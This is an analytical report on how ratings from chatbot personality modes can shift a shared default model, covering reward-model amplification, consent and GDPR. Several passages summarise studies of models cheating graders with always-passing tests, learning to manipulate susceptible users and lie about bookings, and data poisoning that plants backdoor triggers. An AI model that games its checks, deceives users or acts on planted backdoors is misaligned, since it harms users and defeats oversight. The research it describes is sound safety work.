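| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen, cheating | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
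| Llama, cheating | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty kept the habit under the training prompt and removed most of it elsewhere. It worked less well on Llama's cheating, which still appeared in almost a quarter of cases. The researchers got similar results with a simpler method, in which the original model wrote replies under the default prompt and these were mixed into the training data. A company could do this without changing its training objective.

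These are strong results for small models and fixed prompts. The researchers did not test memory, users' ratings, or a character that develops over a long conversation. They taught these habits by imitation, using examples that show the model exactly what to do in the mode.

RL gave a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding problems with an expert-programmer prompt. The grader accepted a test function that the model wrote, so the model could get full reward by writing a test that always passed. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of replies under the programmer prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This is direct evidence that behaviour learned through RL can spread across prompts, though an expert programmer is probably close to the default persona.

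For RL they reversed the two distributions in the penalty and gave it a small weight, w:

loss = RL loss in the mode + w × KL(new default replies ‖ original default replies)

This version gives a larger penalty to behaviour that the original model almost never showed. In the goblin example, the penalty for a rise from 1% to 50% is now 1.61 instead of 0.64. With w set to 0.05, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested. Inoculation prompting left it between 23.3% and 45.1%. An ordinary penalty on changes under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but lost much of the improvement in accuracy.

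The penalty stopped the cheating even under the programmer prompt, where the reward encouraged it. Zhao and colleagues think the penalty kept the model from trying the trick often enough for RL to reinforce it. That is ideal for preventing cheating, but if a company used the same method while rewarding Nerdy for being nerdier, the mode might have trouble learning its personality. Starting with examples of the desired style might help, because imitation kept the goblins in their mode.

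The penalty could also block useful lessons. If Quirky users teach the model which gas plants absorb, the company wants the default answer to change too. It would also want gains in honesty to spread, as OpenAI saw them spread from health conversations to other subjects. In the coding experiment, accuracy under the default prompt rose only from 43.3% to 45.1%, less than three extra problems out of 150. Under the prompt that forbade cheating, it rose from 39.3% to 44.9%, so the penalty did not stop all useful transfer.

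There is other evidence that knowledge transfers between styles. Models that had learned new facts while answering in a hedging tone could generally use them in a confident tone, although skill at chess puzzles transferred less well. A company could avoid relying on such transfer by training the shared model on checked corrections before training the personality modes. Between the two steps, it could save a copy of the shared model as the reference for the penalty.

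That copy has to be free of unwanted behaviour, because the penalty preserves whatever the original default does. If OpenAI had used a model that already mentioned goblins as the reference, the penalty would have made those mentions harder to remove through training.

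## How much can a small group of users shift a shared model?

A company would have less need to protect the default model if a small mode could affect it only slightly. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies, yet its references to goblins still spread beyond it. But those references came from OpenAI's own reward, which it could apply to as many Nerdy rollouts as it chose to generate. Users rate only a few of the replies they receive, so their influence might be much weaker.

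The worry about small groups is that few people rate replies, that these people want different things from everyone else, and that a small amount of feedback can change a model. There is good evidence that ratings are scarce. There is some evidence that rated conversations are unusual, but none that compares personality modes. Experiments confirm that a little feedback can change a model a lot, mainly when the company amplifies it or when nothing else in the training data contradicts it.

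### How few people rate replies

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant that Google's programmers use inside their code editor. The sample was 372 people who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations, but gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 replies, or 0.6% of turns. These ratings came from about 120 conversations (2%), so at most about 120 people gave them, and at least two thirds of these regular users rated nothing in nine weeks.

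People express opinions in their messages much more often than they click feedback buttons. Nam and colleagues used a model to detect positive or negative sentiment, and it found some in about 8% of messages, nearly all of it negative. A company that learns from what users write therefore gets feedback from more users than one that relies on buttons.

A few people could bias the result by supplying most of the ratings. Suppose 990 people rate one reply each and ten people rate 100 each. Those ten are 1% of the raters, but they supply 1,000 of the 1,990 ratings, just over half. Rating only a small share of replies does not by itself bias the result. If users rated a random 0.6% of 100 million replies, the company would have 600,000 ratings and could estimate the share of liked replies to within about 0.13 percentage points.

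No AI company seems to have published figures on how its ratings are spread across users, or on how often people rate replies in each personality mode. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether users of ChatGPT's Quirky mode supply 1% of its ratings or 20%. A company would need the same figures to calculate corrective weights.

### Whether raters differ from other users

The best evidence on what people rate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations where Claude might weaken a user's own judgement, for example by confirming a delusion or deciding whether the user should leave a partner. Part of the study covers more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. According to the paper, rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic and may include more of these problematic cases.

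Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also rated conversations above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to regret something they had done on Claude's advice. A thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence about harm that the user hasn't noticed.

The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. Problematic conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* suggests this may be partly because better models make fewer basic mistakes. If fewer people click thumbs-down over simple errors, emotional conversations make up more of the remaining rated conversations.

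These tastes don't necessarily reach the model. The same study tested a standard preference model (also called a reward model) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, and the preference model picked the best. Its choices didn't change the share of potentially harmful replies much. Raw thumbs data would apparently have favoured such replies more strongly.

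*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined written praise instead of clicks in public chat logs. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, partly because some users praised the model for agreeing to requests it should have refused. The praised requests were also the most poorly written in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models, but the best written in WildChat, where people mostly used the model for everyday tasks. However, the model used to label messages as praise, complaint or neither was unreliable, matching the researchers' own labels only 55% of the time on full conversations.

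Both studies compare conversations rather than groups of people. Nobody seems to have measured whether Quirky users differ from default users in how much they value accuracy or how susceptible they are to flattery. Such differences would matter more for the default model than their taste in tone.

### How Meta amplified a rare reaction

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of training a widely used assistant on a rare kind of feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The paper reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The reactions were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. People often used them to end a chat warmly.

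Meta chose the heart reaction partly because people who gave it were more likely to keep using the chatbot. It trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. A random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so Meta deliberately included more, for a total of 100,000 in its million training examples.

Upsampling multiplied the odds of a heart in the data by

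(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111

Replies containing the word "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In ordinary use, that is roughly 0.2% against 0.1%. After upsampling, the probabilities are about 18% and 10%, so the gap grows from 0.1 to eight percentage points. Upsampling multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so in principle the replies stay in the same order. But the reward model gets far more examples of what people love, and the wider gaps between scores have more effect if a company adds those scores to others.

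Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and Meta used the highest-scoring one to update it. This amplifies a preference again. Suppose 10% of the replies are unusually cheerful and the reward model always prefers those. The chance that at least one of the four replies is cheerful is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so cheerful replies make up about 34% of the ones selected, regardless of how many people clicked the heart.

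All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the Love score. Meta tested each on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

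The 28% increase is well established statistically, but the 9.7% increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. The helpfulness score, which comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' preferences, fell by about 4% in the middle version and 16% in the last. The rate of safety violations in Meta's tests rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions trained on Love.

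The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. It had learned to associate farewells with hearts, though users who gave a heart at the end of a good conversation didn't necessarily want it to end. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta also found that the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

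The side effects reached many more people than had sent the reactions. Hearts rose 28% from a base of 0.1%, which is 280 more per million replies. Replies containing "bye" rose by 20,800 per million, or about 74 for each additional heart.

Han and colleagues' experiment shows that a company's decisions can matter more than the number of people who react. Users hearted one message in a thousand, but Meta gave hearts 23% of the total reward weight (0.3 out of 1.3). A company that upsampled ratings from a small mode to avoid losing them could likewise give them a large influence on its default without intending to. The reactions came from Meta AI's users in general, however, so the experiment does not show what happens when one personality mode's feedback reaches the default.

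### Why a small group usually loses a direct vote

Without amplification, researchers more often find that small groups have too little influence. When a company combines everyone's comparisons into one reward model, the most common preference tends to win. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) varied the proportions of two groups in the training data and found that a single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) also objects that a single reward model favours dominant groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each opinion influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it and limits how far a group can manipulate the outcome.

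The newest small simulation is weak evidence of how much a small group can shift a shared model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, created 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 liked concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model predicted the preferences of what they call the majority group 56.2% of the time, and those of the other two groups about 41% of the time. Giving each group its own reward model raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. But because the groups were the same size, the results show little about the effect of a group's size. The single reward model was also less accurate overall than a coin toss.

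The general finding still holds when everyone judges the same choice. A small group has a better chance of shifting the model when the model can distinguish the group's members from other users, or when nobody else has judged the behaviour the group likes.

### Models that learn whom to treat differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a model can recognize a small group. The researchers used AI models to play users who asked a chatbot for emotional support, often about a temptation such as drugs or theft. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sensible advice. A few, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The researchers then repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on the ratings and collected new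 ones.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by other differences in the users' descriptions, without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

The result makes sense if the average reward is split into two parts:

average reward = 0.02 × reward from susceptible users + 0.98 × reward from the others

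If the chatbot has to treat all users alike, encouraging a harmful habit pleases 2% of them and displeases 98%, so training discourages it. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can please the 2% by encouraging the habit only with them, without displeasing anyone else. A smaller group provides fewer examples from which to learn this, but the most rewarding behaviour is the same whether the group makes up 2% of users or half.

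Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases. In a separate test, the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

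These were small models from 2024, and all the users were simulated. The researchers argue that a few real people rating this way would be enough to cause the problem. That is plausible, since Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that might harm them. But real ratings are less consistent than simulated ones, and a company would normally combine them with other rewards.

### When a hundred ratings outweigh ten thousand

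Hostile users could shift a shared model without belonging to any recognizable group. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, tested whether someone could change a model just by chatting with it and rating its replies. The attacker got the model to produce a false claim some of the time and gave a thumbs-up whenever it did. The researchers added these ratings to a public dataset of ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

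With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice questions about financial news. Without hostile examples, it did so in 34%, because it often guessed. Adding more ordinary feedback barely reduced the effect, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them hostile, it went back to its original answers on factual questions. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Computer code was the exception, with the model using an insecure method in 60% of its open-ended solutions when 200 of 2,000 examples were hostile. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to replace facts it has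 learned.

They also offer an explanation for why the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. The total push that training gives towards a claim is roughly

total push = n × g + N × h

where n is the number of hostile examples and g is the average push from each. N is the number of ordinary examples and h is their average push on the same claim. If the ordinary feedback concerns poems, recipes and homework, h is close to zero. The total is then about n × g, whether N is 1,000 or a million. If g is 1, the 100 hostile examples give a push of 100. The 10,000 ordinary ones could cancel it by pushing back only a hundredth as hard each, but they have to be about the same thing.

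This reasoning assumes the company trains on all its data. If it instead samples a fixed number of examples from a growing pool, it picks fewer hostile ones, and their share of the pool matters again.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern much earlier in training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and hid a few documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

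Fine-tuning an existing model produced similar results, but in another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The ordinary documents did not contain the chosen phrase, so they did not contradict the hidden behavior tied to it. A liking for jokes is different because ordinary users also encounter jokes and can object to them.

### What happens when a company adds ordinary feedback

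Mixing a mode's feedback with as much default feedback as possible may not be the safest approach. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can sometimes strengthen a behaviour, but only when a particular cue is present. It calls this cue a trigger and the hidden behaviour attached to it a backdoor.

In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists written without the German instruction for other people. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

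Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the original lists, the trigger (Michael) and the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appear together. Training can attribute the German influence to either, and tends to attribute it to the task because this requires a smaller change. Ordinary lists for other users show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is then

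L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of examples with the trigger, m is the number of ordinary examples and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with p at 5,000, L is 3% when there are no ordinary examples. It rises to 76% when there are 100,000 closely matching ones. If the ordinary examples are about something unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 3%.

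The effect also requires enough examples with the trigger. One model trained on 100,000 ordinary lists needed about 500 more from the German-speaking source to show it. When the researchers removed all the names, the German answers disappeared.

Another of their experiments is closer to a personality mode, because the trigger was a system prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass a grading script. The training examples with this prompt showed the model gaming its tasks. When all the examples had the prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under it were misaligned. When only 20% had it and the rest were normal answers under an ordinary assistant prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%. That same model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, about the same as before training, so a company that tested only its default would have missed the problem.

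Mixing in ordinary data weakens some effects. Rando and Tramèr found in 2023, as Clarke and colleagues note, that hostile examples had to make up about 5% of the preference data to create a backdoor that worked on any request. Schrodi and colleagues found that a hidden preference almost disappeared when a quarter of the examples came from a model without it. So there is no fixed rule for how much ordinary data makes a small group's feedback harmless.

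For a personality mode, these results give some support to training on labelled feedback from both groups. If Quirky and default users rate answers to the same questions, the contrast should help the model connect whimsy with the Quirky prompt and keep it out of the default. But this training could also strengthen an undesirable habit for the people who use Quirky. Clarke and colleagues tested small models that imitated examples, so training on ratings may not work the same way.

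### How far this applies to sincere users

Most people who choose Quirky aren't trying to change the model for anyone else. They disagree among themselves, so their ratings partly cancel out, whereas a hostile group can make all its ratings favour one claim. If 60% of sincere Quirky ratings favour puns and 40% oppose them, it takes 500 of them to produce the same net push as 100 hostile ratings.

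That offers little protection in a product as large as ChatGPT. Suppose that 2.5% of a billion replies come from one mode, and that its users rate 0.6% of them, as programmers at Google did. The mode then supplies 150,000 ratings, while the experiments with hostile examples needed a few hundred. Even a small mode is therefore unlikely to have too few ratings to affect the default.

Whether default users have judged the same behaviour matters more. Suppose 55 Quirky users compare an explanation containing a creature metaphor with a plain one, and 50 choose the metaphor. If nobody else makes this comparison and the reward model isn't given the personality setting, it scores the metaphor about 2.3 higher (log(50/5)). If 500 default users also make the comparison and 80% choose the plain version, the totals are 150 votes for the metaphor and 405 against, and the metaphor scores about 1.0 lower.

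Default users' feedback can outweigh a small group's on long answers or exclamation marks, but not on an odd metaphor that default users seldom see. The results on hostile feedback apply best to sincere users when they reward rare traits like this. Those results also suggest that style is easier to shift than knowledge. A model can already write whimsically, just as the models in the MIT study could already write code the insecure way. Sincere users who occasionally reward a wrong fact are less likely to make the default model repeat it in open-ended answers.

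The evidence about susceptible users is more relevant to people who use a mode than to the default model. A Friendly system prompt lets the model easily recognize Friendly users. If many of them reward flattery, the model could learn to flatter them and remain honest with everyone else. Excluding their ratings from the default's training would not help them, and testing the default would not reveal the problem. If the company removed the setting from its records, the model might rely on other signs, such as affectionate writing, and also flatter default users who write that way.

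A sincere minority can also influence everyone's model if the company decides to listen to it. OpenAI brought back GPT‑4o in 2025 after complaints from some paying users who liked its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, including improvements to personality. By the time it announced GPT‑4o's retirement in early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. That figure doesn't show how many people had complained, and OpenAI doesn't say that it trained on their ratings. A rule about using mode feedback as training data would not have affected this kind of influence.

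## What users agree to, and who else is affected

Most people whose ratings shift a shared model probably never meant to change it for anyone else. Someone who selects ChatGPT's Quirky personality agrees to jokes in their own chats. If they leave training switched on, they also let OpenAI use those chats to improve its products. Changing the responses other people get goes further than either of these permissions.

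Choosing a personality does not mean agreeing to training, because the companies treat these as separate choices. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's model-improvement setting under "Data controls" and its memory settings under "Personalization". Users can allow or refuse training whichever personality they pick.

It is harder to say whether agreeing to training includes agreeing to change the default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says the ChatGPT switch is called "Improve the model for everyone". Someone who has read that label has little reason to complain that OpenAI changed the model for everyone. But the switch is on by default for personal accounts, so many people who allow training may never have seen it. The switch is also labelled as an improvement. A user who corrects a mistake about the chemistry of photosynthesis would presumably be happy for everyone to get the correct answer,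 but one who clicks thumbs-up on a joke could reasonably expect OpenAI to make Quirky funnier, and nothing in the label suggests otherwise.

A user who chooses Quirky mode can't consent on behalf of a student whose default model changes as a result. The user's permission can make it fair to use their own data, but the company is responsible for deciding whether the student should get more jokes, and it can't use the user's settings to justify that decision.

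### What the companies' notices cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train on some chats from their consumer products. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists users' feedback and the instructions they write for Gems among the data Google uses to improve its services and AI models. Meta trains on people's interactions with its AI features on a rolling basis, and says labels on its training data might show human ratings. The table compares what the four companies tell personal account holders.

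| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Yes |
| What a rating sends | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | With "Keep activity" off, the last 24 hours of chats | Not specified |
| Can a rating count after an opt-out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
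| How long the company keeps rated chats | Not specified | Up to five years | Up to three years, if reviewed | Not specified |
| Optional settings named | None | Custom styles, conversation preferences | Gems, saved instructions | None |
| Date | 13 March 2026 (policy page); help pages undated | Undated; privacy policy 5 May 2026 | 13 October 2026 (notice); 26 October 2026 (questions and answers) | Undated |

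At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a rating can override the user's refusal to share. If someone has opted out of training in ChatGPT and clicks thumbs-up on one joke, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google can collect more than one conversation, along with uploaded files and content from connected apps. If a person with "Keep activity" off asks Gemini about a divorce in the morning and rates a cocktail recipe in the evening, Google can collect the divorce questions as context for the rating.

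Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but it may train on a conversation that an employee rates. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons. If they stay on, an employee who rates a reply because it was witty can release the employer's material for training.

Sources describe Anthropic's default differently. In its 2025 *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic told existing consumers that after 8 October they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, instead describes training as on by default with an opt-out in its summary, *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*. It agrees that Anthropic can still train on a rated conversation after the user opts out.

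Sources conflict more sharply over whether people could object to Meta training on their chats with Meta AI. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), they could not. But an undated copy of Meta's objection form covers both public posts and "your interactions with AI at Meta features". Meta may have widened the form after the Hamburg notice, but we can't tell without knowing the copy's date. Meta's announcement of its European training plans, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), said that interactions with Meta AI would be used, but mentioned only public data when describing the right to object.

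None of these notices says whether a rating given in a personality mode, such as a like for a joke in Quirky, will shape the default model for people outside that mode. Anthropic's comes closest because it mentions custom styles. OpenAI's main training page mentions neither personalities nor custom instructions.

Companies can also change their terms after people have rated replies. In February 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and disclose the change only through a quiet, retroactive edit to its terms.

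That warning would matter if a company had promised to use Quirky ratings only for Quirky and then used old ratings to train the default. It protects users much less if the terms already allowed the company to "improve our models", because the company would not need to amend them. Anthropic's 2025 change required users to make a choice, and the longer retention period covered only new or resumed chats, so it was not quiet in this sense. Facebook's change that December was broader. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that the revised privacy policy covers feedback given to Meta's AI and adds developing that AI as a purpose.

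In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, and its inquiry focused more on children's safety than on training terms.

### What a thumbs-up lets a user say

A user who wanted a rating to count only for Quirky would need some way to tell the company. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied what ChatGPT's feedback features allow people to express. They surveyed 526 users in May 2023, of whom 84.2% had given feedback through the interface. Thumbs were the most common method, used by 76.0% of all respondents, while 62.9% had judged whether a regenerated reply was better or worse than the first and only 29.0% had written a comment.

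The comment window had checkboxes based on whether a reply was helpful, honest and harmless. A user could have typed that a joke suited the character but would annoy anyone else, though most people never typed anything. Users could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned that the answer was wrong, or discuss it with other users through the interface. Of the 152 people who had written comments, 11.2% had heard back from OpenAI.

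When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked people their main reason for writing comments, the most common answer was to contribute to AI development. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed reasons. This supports the companies, because at least some people who give feedback want to influence the model beyond their own chats.

The survey can't show how widespread that wish is. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT's users. They recruited partly through developer forums, and 41.0% of respondents had used AI or data science tools beyond a basic level before they tried ChatGPT. The survey also predates today's personality menu, so respondents were not rating replies from modes such as Quirky.

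A company could ask a question after some thumbs-ups, such as "Was this a good answer, or a good Quirky answer?" The reply would give the user a say in whether the rating also affects the default model, and help the company separate the answer's quality from its fit with the character. But people already rate very few replies, and an extra question might discourage some of them. Asking it after only one rating in twenty would reduce that risk.

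### European rules on using data for a new purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means information about a person who can be identified. Under its purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect such data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not use it further in ways that are incompatible with those purposes.

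Suppose a company had told users that it collected ratings only to tune their own chats. Training the default on those ratings would be a new purpose. Without users' consent, or a law that allowed the new use, the company would have to consider five things under Article 6(4):

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the users
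- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the people concerned
- what safeguards it has, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Training the default model on a thumbs-up for a joke about photosynthesis would do fairly well on this test. The data are harmless, the product is the same and the user is unlikely to be harmed. The context is less favourable, since the user was judging a character they had chosen. If the same conversation included details of an illness, the sensitivity of that information would count heavily against the company.

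Companies can avoid much of this test by naming model improvement as a purpose from the start. The question is then whether "improving our models" is specific enough to cover changes to the default's personality. A user could object that the phrase would cover almost any change, and the company could reply that it can't list every trait a model might learn. That reply is reasonable for traits nobody foresaw, but a company that deliberately uses Quirky ratings to train the default knows this in advance and could say so in a sentence.

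A company also needs a legal basis for using the data. One is consent. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, the company must be able to show that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops later use but does not make earlier use unlawful. Another basis is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking if its interest is genuine and people's rights do not outweigh it. People can then object under Article 21, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

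Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature and on legitimate interest for improving its models with people's chats. Someone who turns Memory off has therefore withdrawn consent to personalization only. To stop Google from training its models on their chats, they have to object or change a different setting.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how legitimate interest applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The test is whether the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, whether the company needs the data to pursue it, and whether people's interests and rights override it. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example of an interest that may qualify.

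Necessity could be the harder part to show for mode feedback. The EDPB tells regulators to check whether the company could reach its goal in a less intrusive way. A company can ask default users which tone they prefer, so it would have trouble showing that it needs whole conversations from Quirky users to find out. It has a better case for factual corrections.

Regulators weighing people's interests also consider what users could reasonably expect. The EDPB lists the information users received, the nature of the service and its privacy settings as relevant. The name "Improve the model for everyone" supports OpenAI's case, but the lack of any mention of personalities weakens it.

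The EDPB opinion leaves much undecided. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the opinion doesn't cover special categories of data, such as health data, or whether data collected for one purpose may be used for another. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national regulators to reach different answers.

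The GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that they comply, and requires most large companies to document their purposes, types of data and planned retention periods. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, or DPC (2025), reviewed Meta's plan to train on public posts. As a result, Meta updated its assessments of its legitimate interest, the risks to people, and whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one. The DPC also required a later report on how well the safeguards worked. A company that wanted to train its default model on feedback from personality modes could write the same documents about that specific use, which would show whether it had considered narrower options.

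By late 2026 the EU was still negotiating changes to these rules, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Another part of the package had already postponed some deadlines in the EU's AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the national governments had agreed their position on the data protection changes on 21 October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, explains that the governments' text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Companies often rely on that basis already, but its legal status has been disputed.

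The privacy group noyb sees a much larger change, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights. On KIberblick's reading, noyb overstates the legal effect, because the proposal refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes weighing companies' interests against people's rights. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object, which the governments present as a safeguard, would apply even if the new text didn't mention it.

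Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that its political groups were still far apart. Even if the governments' text became law unchanged, it would make training on chats easier to justify in general, but it would not settle whether preferences users express in Quirky mode should be used to train the default model.

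### One user who changes her mind

Suppose a woman in Berlin turns on a Quirky personality and writes in her custom instructions that she has type 1 diabetes. She asks what to eat before a run, gets a funny answer and clicks thumbs-up. A month later she regrets it, so she turns the personality off, deletes her instructions and the chat, and opts out of training.

The settings are easy to undo. Once she deletes the instructions, the company can stop placing them before her messages, and new replies need not mention diabetes. Deleting them does not affect the copies the company saved with earlier chats.

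Deleting a chat may keep it out of future training, and Anthropic promises this for deleted conversations. Opting out is less effective because OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, so if a user opts out without deleting earlier chats, those chats could remain available for training.

Rating a chat may create a copy that remains after the user deletes the original. Google keeps reviewed chats and the related feedback for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic does not make clear whether deleting a rated conversation also deletes the copy it keeps as feedback. Clark (2023), in *Privacy Matters*, describes a command, "/reset-ai", that deletes what a person has shared in a chat with Meta's AI, but does not say whether it also deletes data that Meta has already selected for training.

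Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback, which protects her privacy but makes it harder for her to withdraw a rating, because the company may no longer be able to tell which one was hers. The GDPR generally doesn't require a company to keep identifying details solely to answer such requests. The company could give her a random receipt number when she submits a rating and store that number with it instead of her name. She could then quote the number later to have the record deleted.

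Her diabetes raises a separate problem. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Writing custom instructions so that the assistant suggests suitable snacks is not obviously explicit consent to train a model on data about her illness. Anthropic's automated tools for filtering or obscuring sensitive data reduce the risk but will miss some cases. According to KIberblick, the governments' proposal would let health data remain in training data only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies.

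If the company finds her record before training starts, it can delete the record. After training, the fix depends on which model learned from it. A reward model is relatively easy to repair. In the earlier example, 50 of 55 Quirky users preferred a creature metaphor, and the reward model scored it about 2.30 higher than the plain version. If she was one of the 50, retraining without her vote would lower the gap to log(49/5), or about 2.28.

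The assistant is much harder to repair, because each training step starts from the weights the previous steps produced. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target value. The target is 1 for her rating and 0 for the next two examples, so the weight moves to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Without her rating, it would have stayed at 0. Subtracting the 0.5 that her rating added would give −0.375, which is further from 0 than leaving the weight at 0.125.

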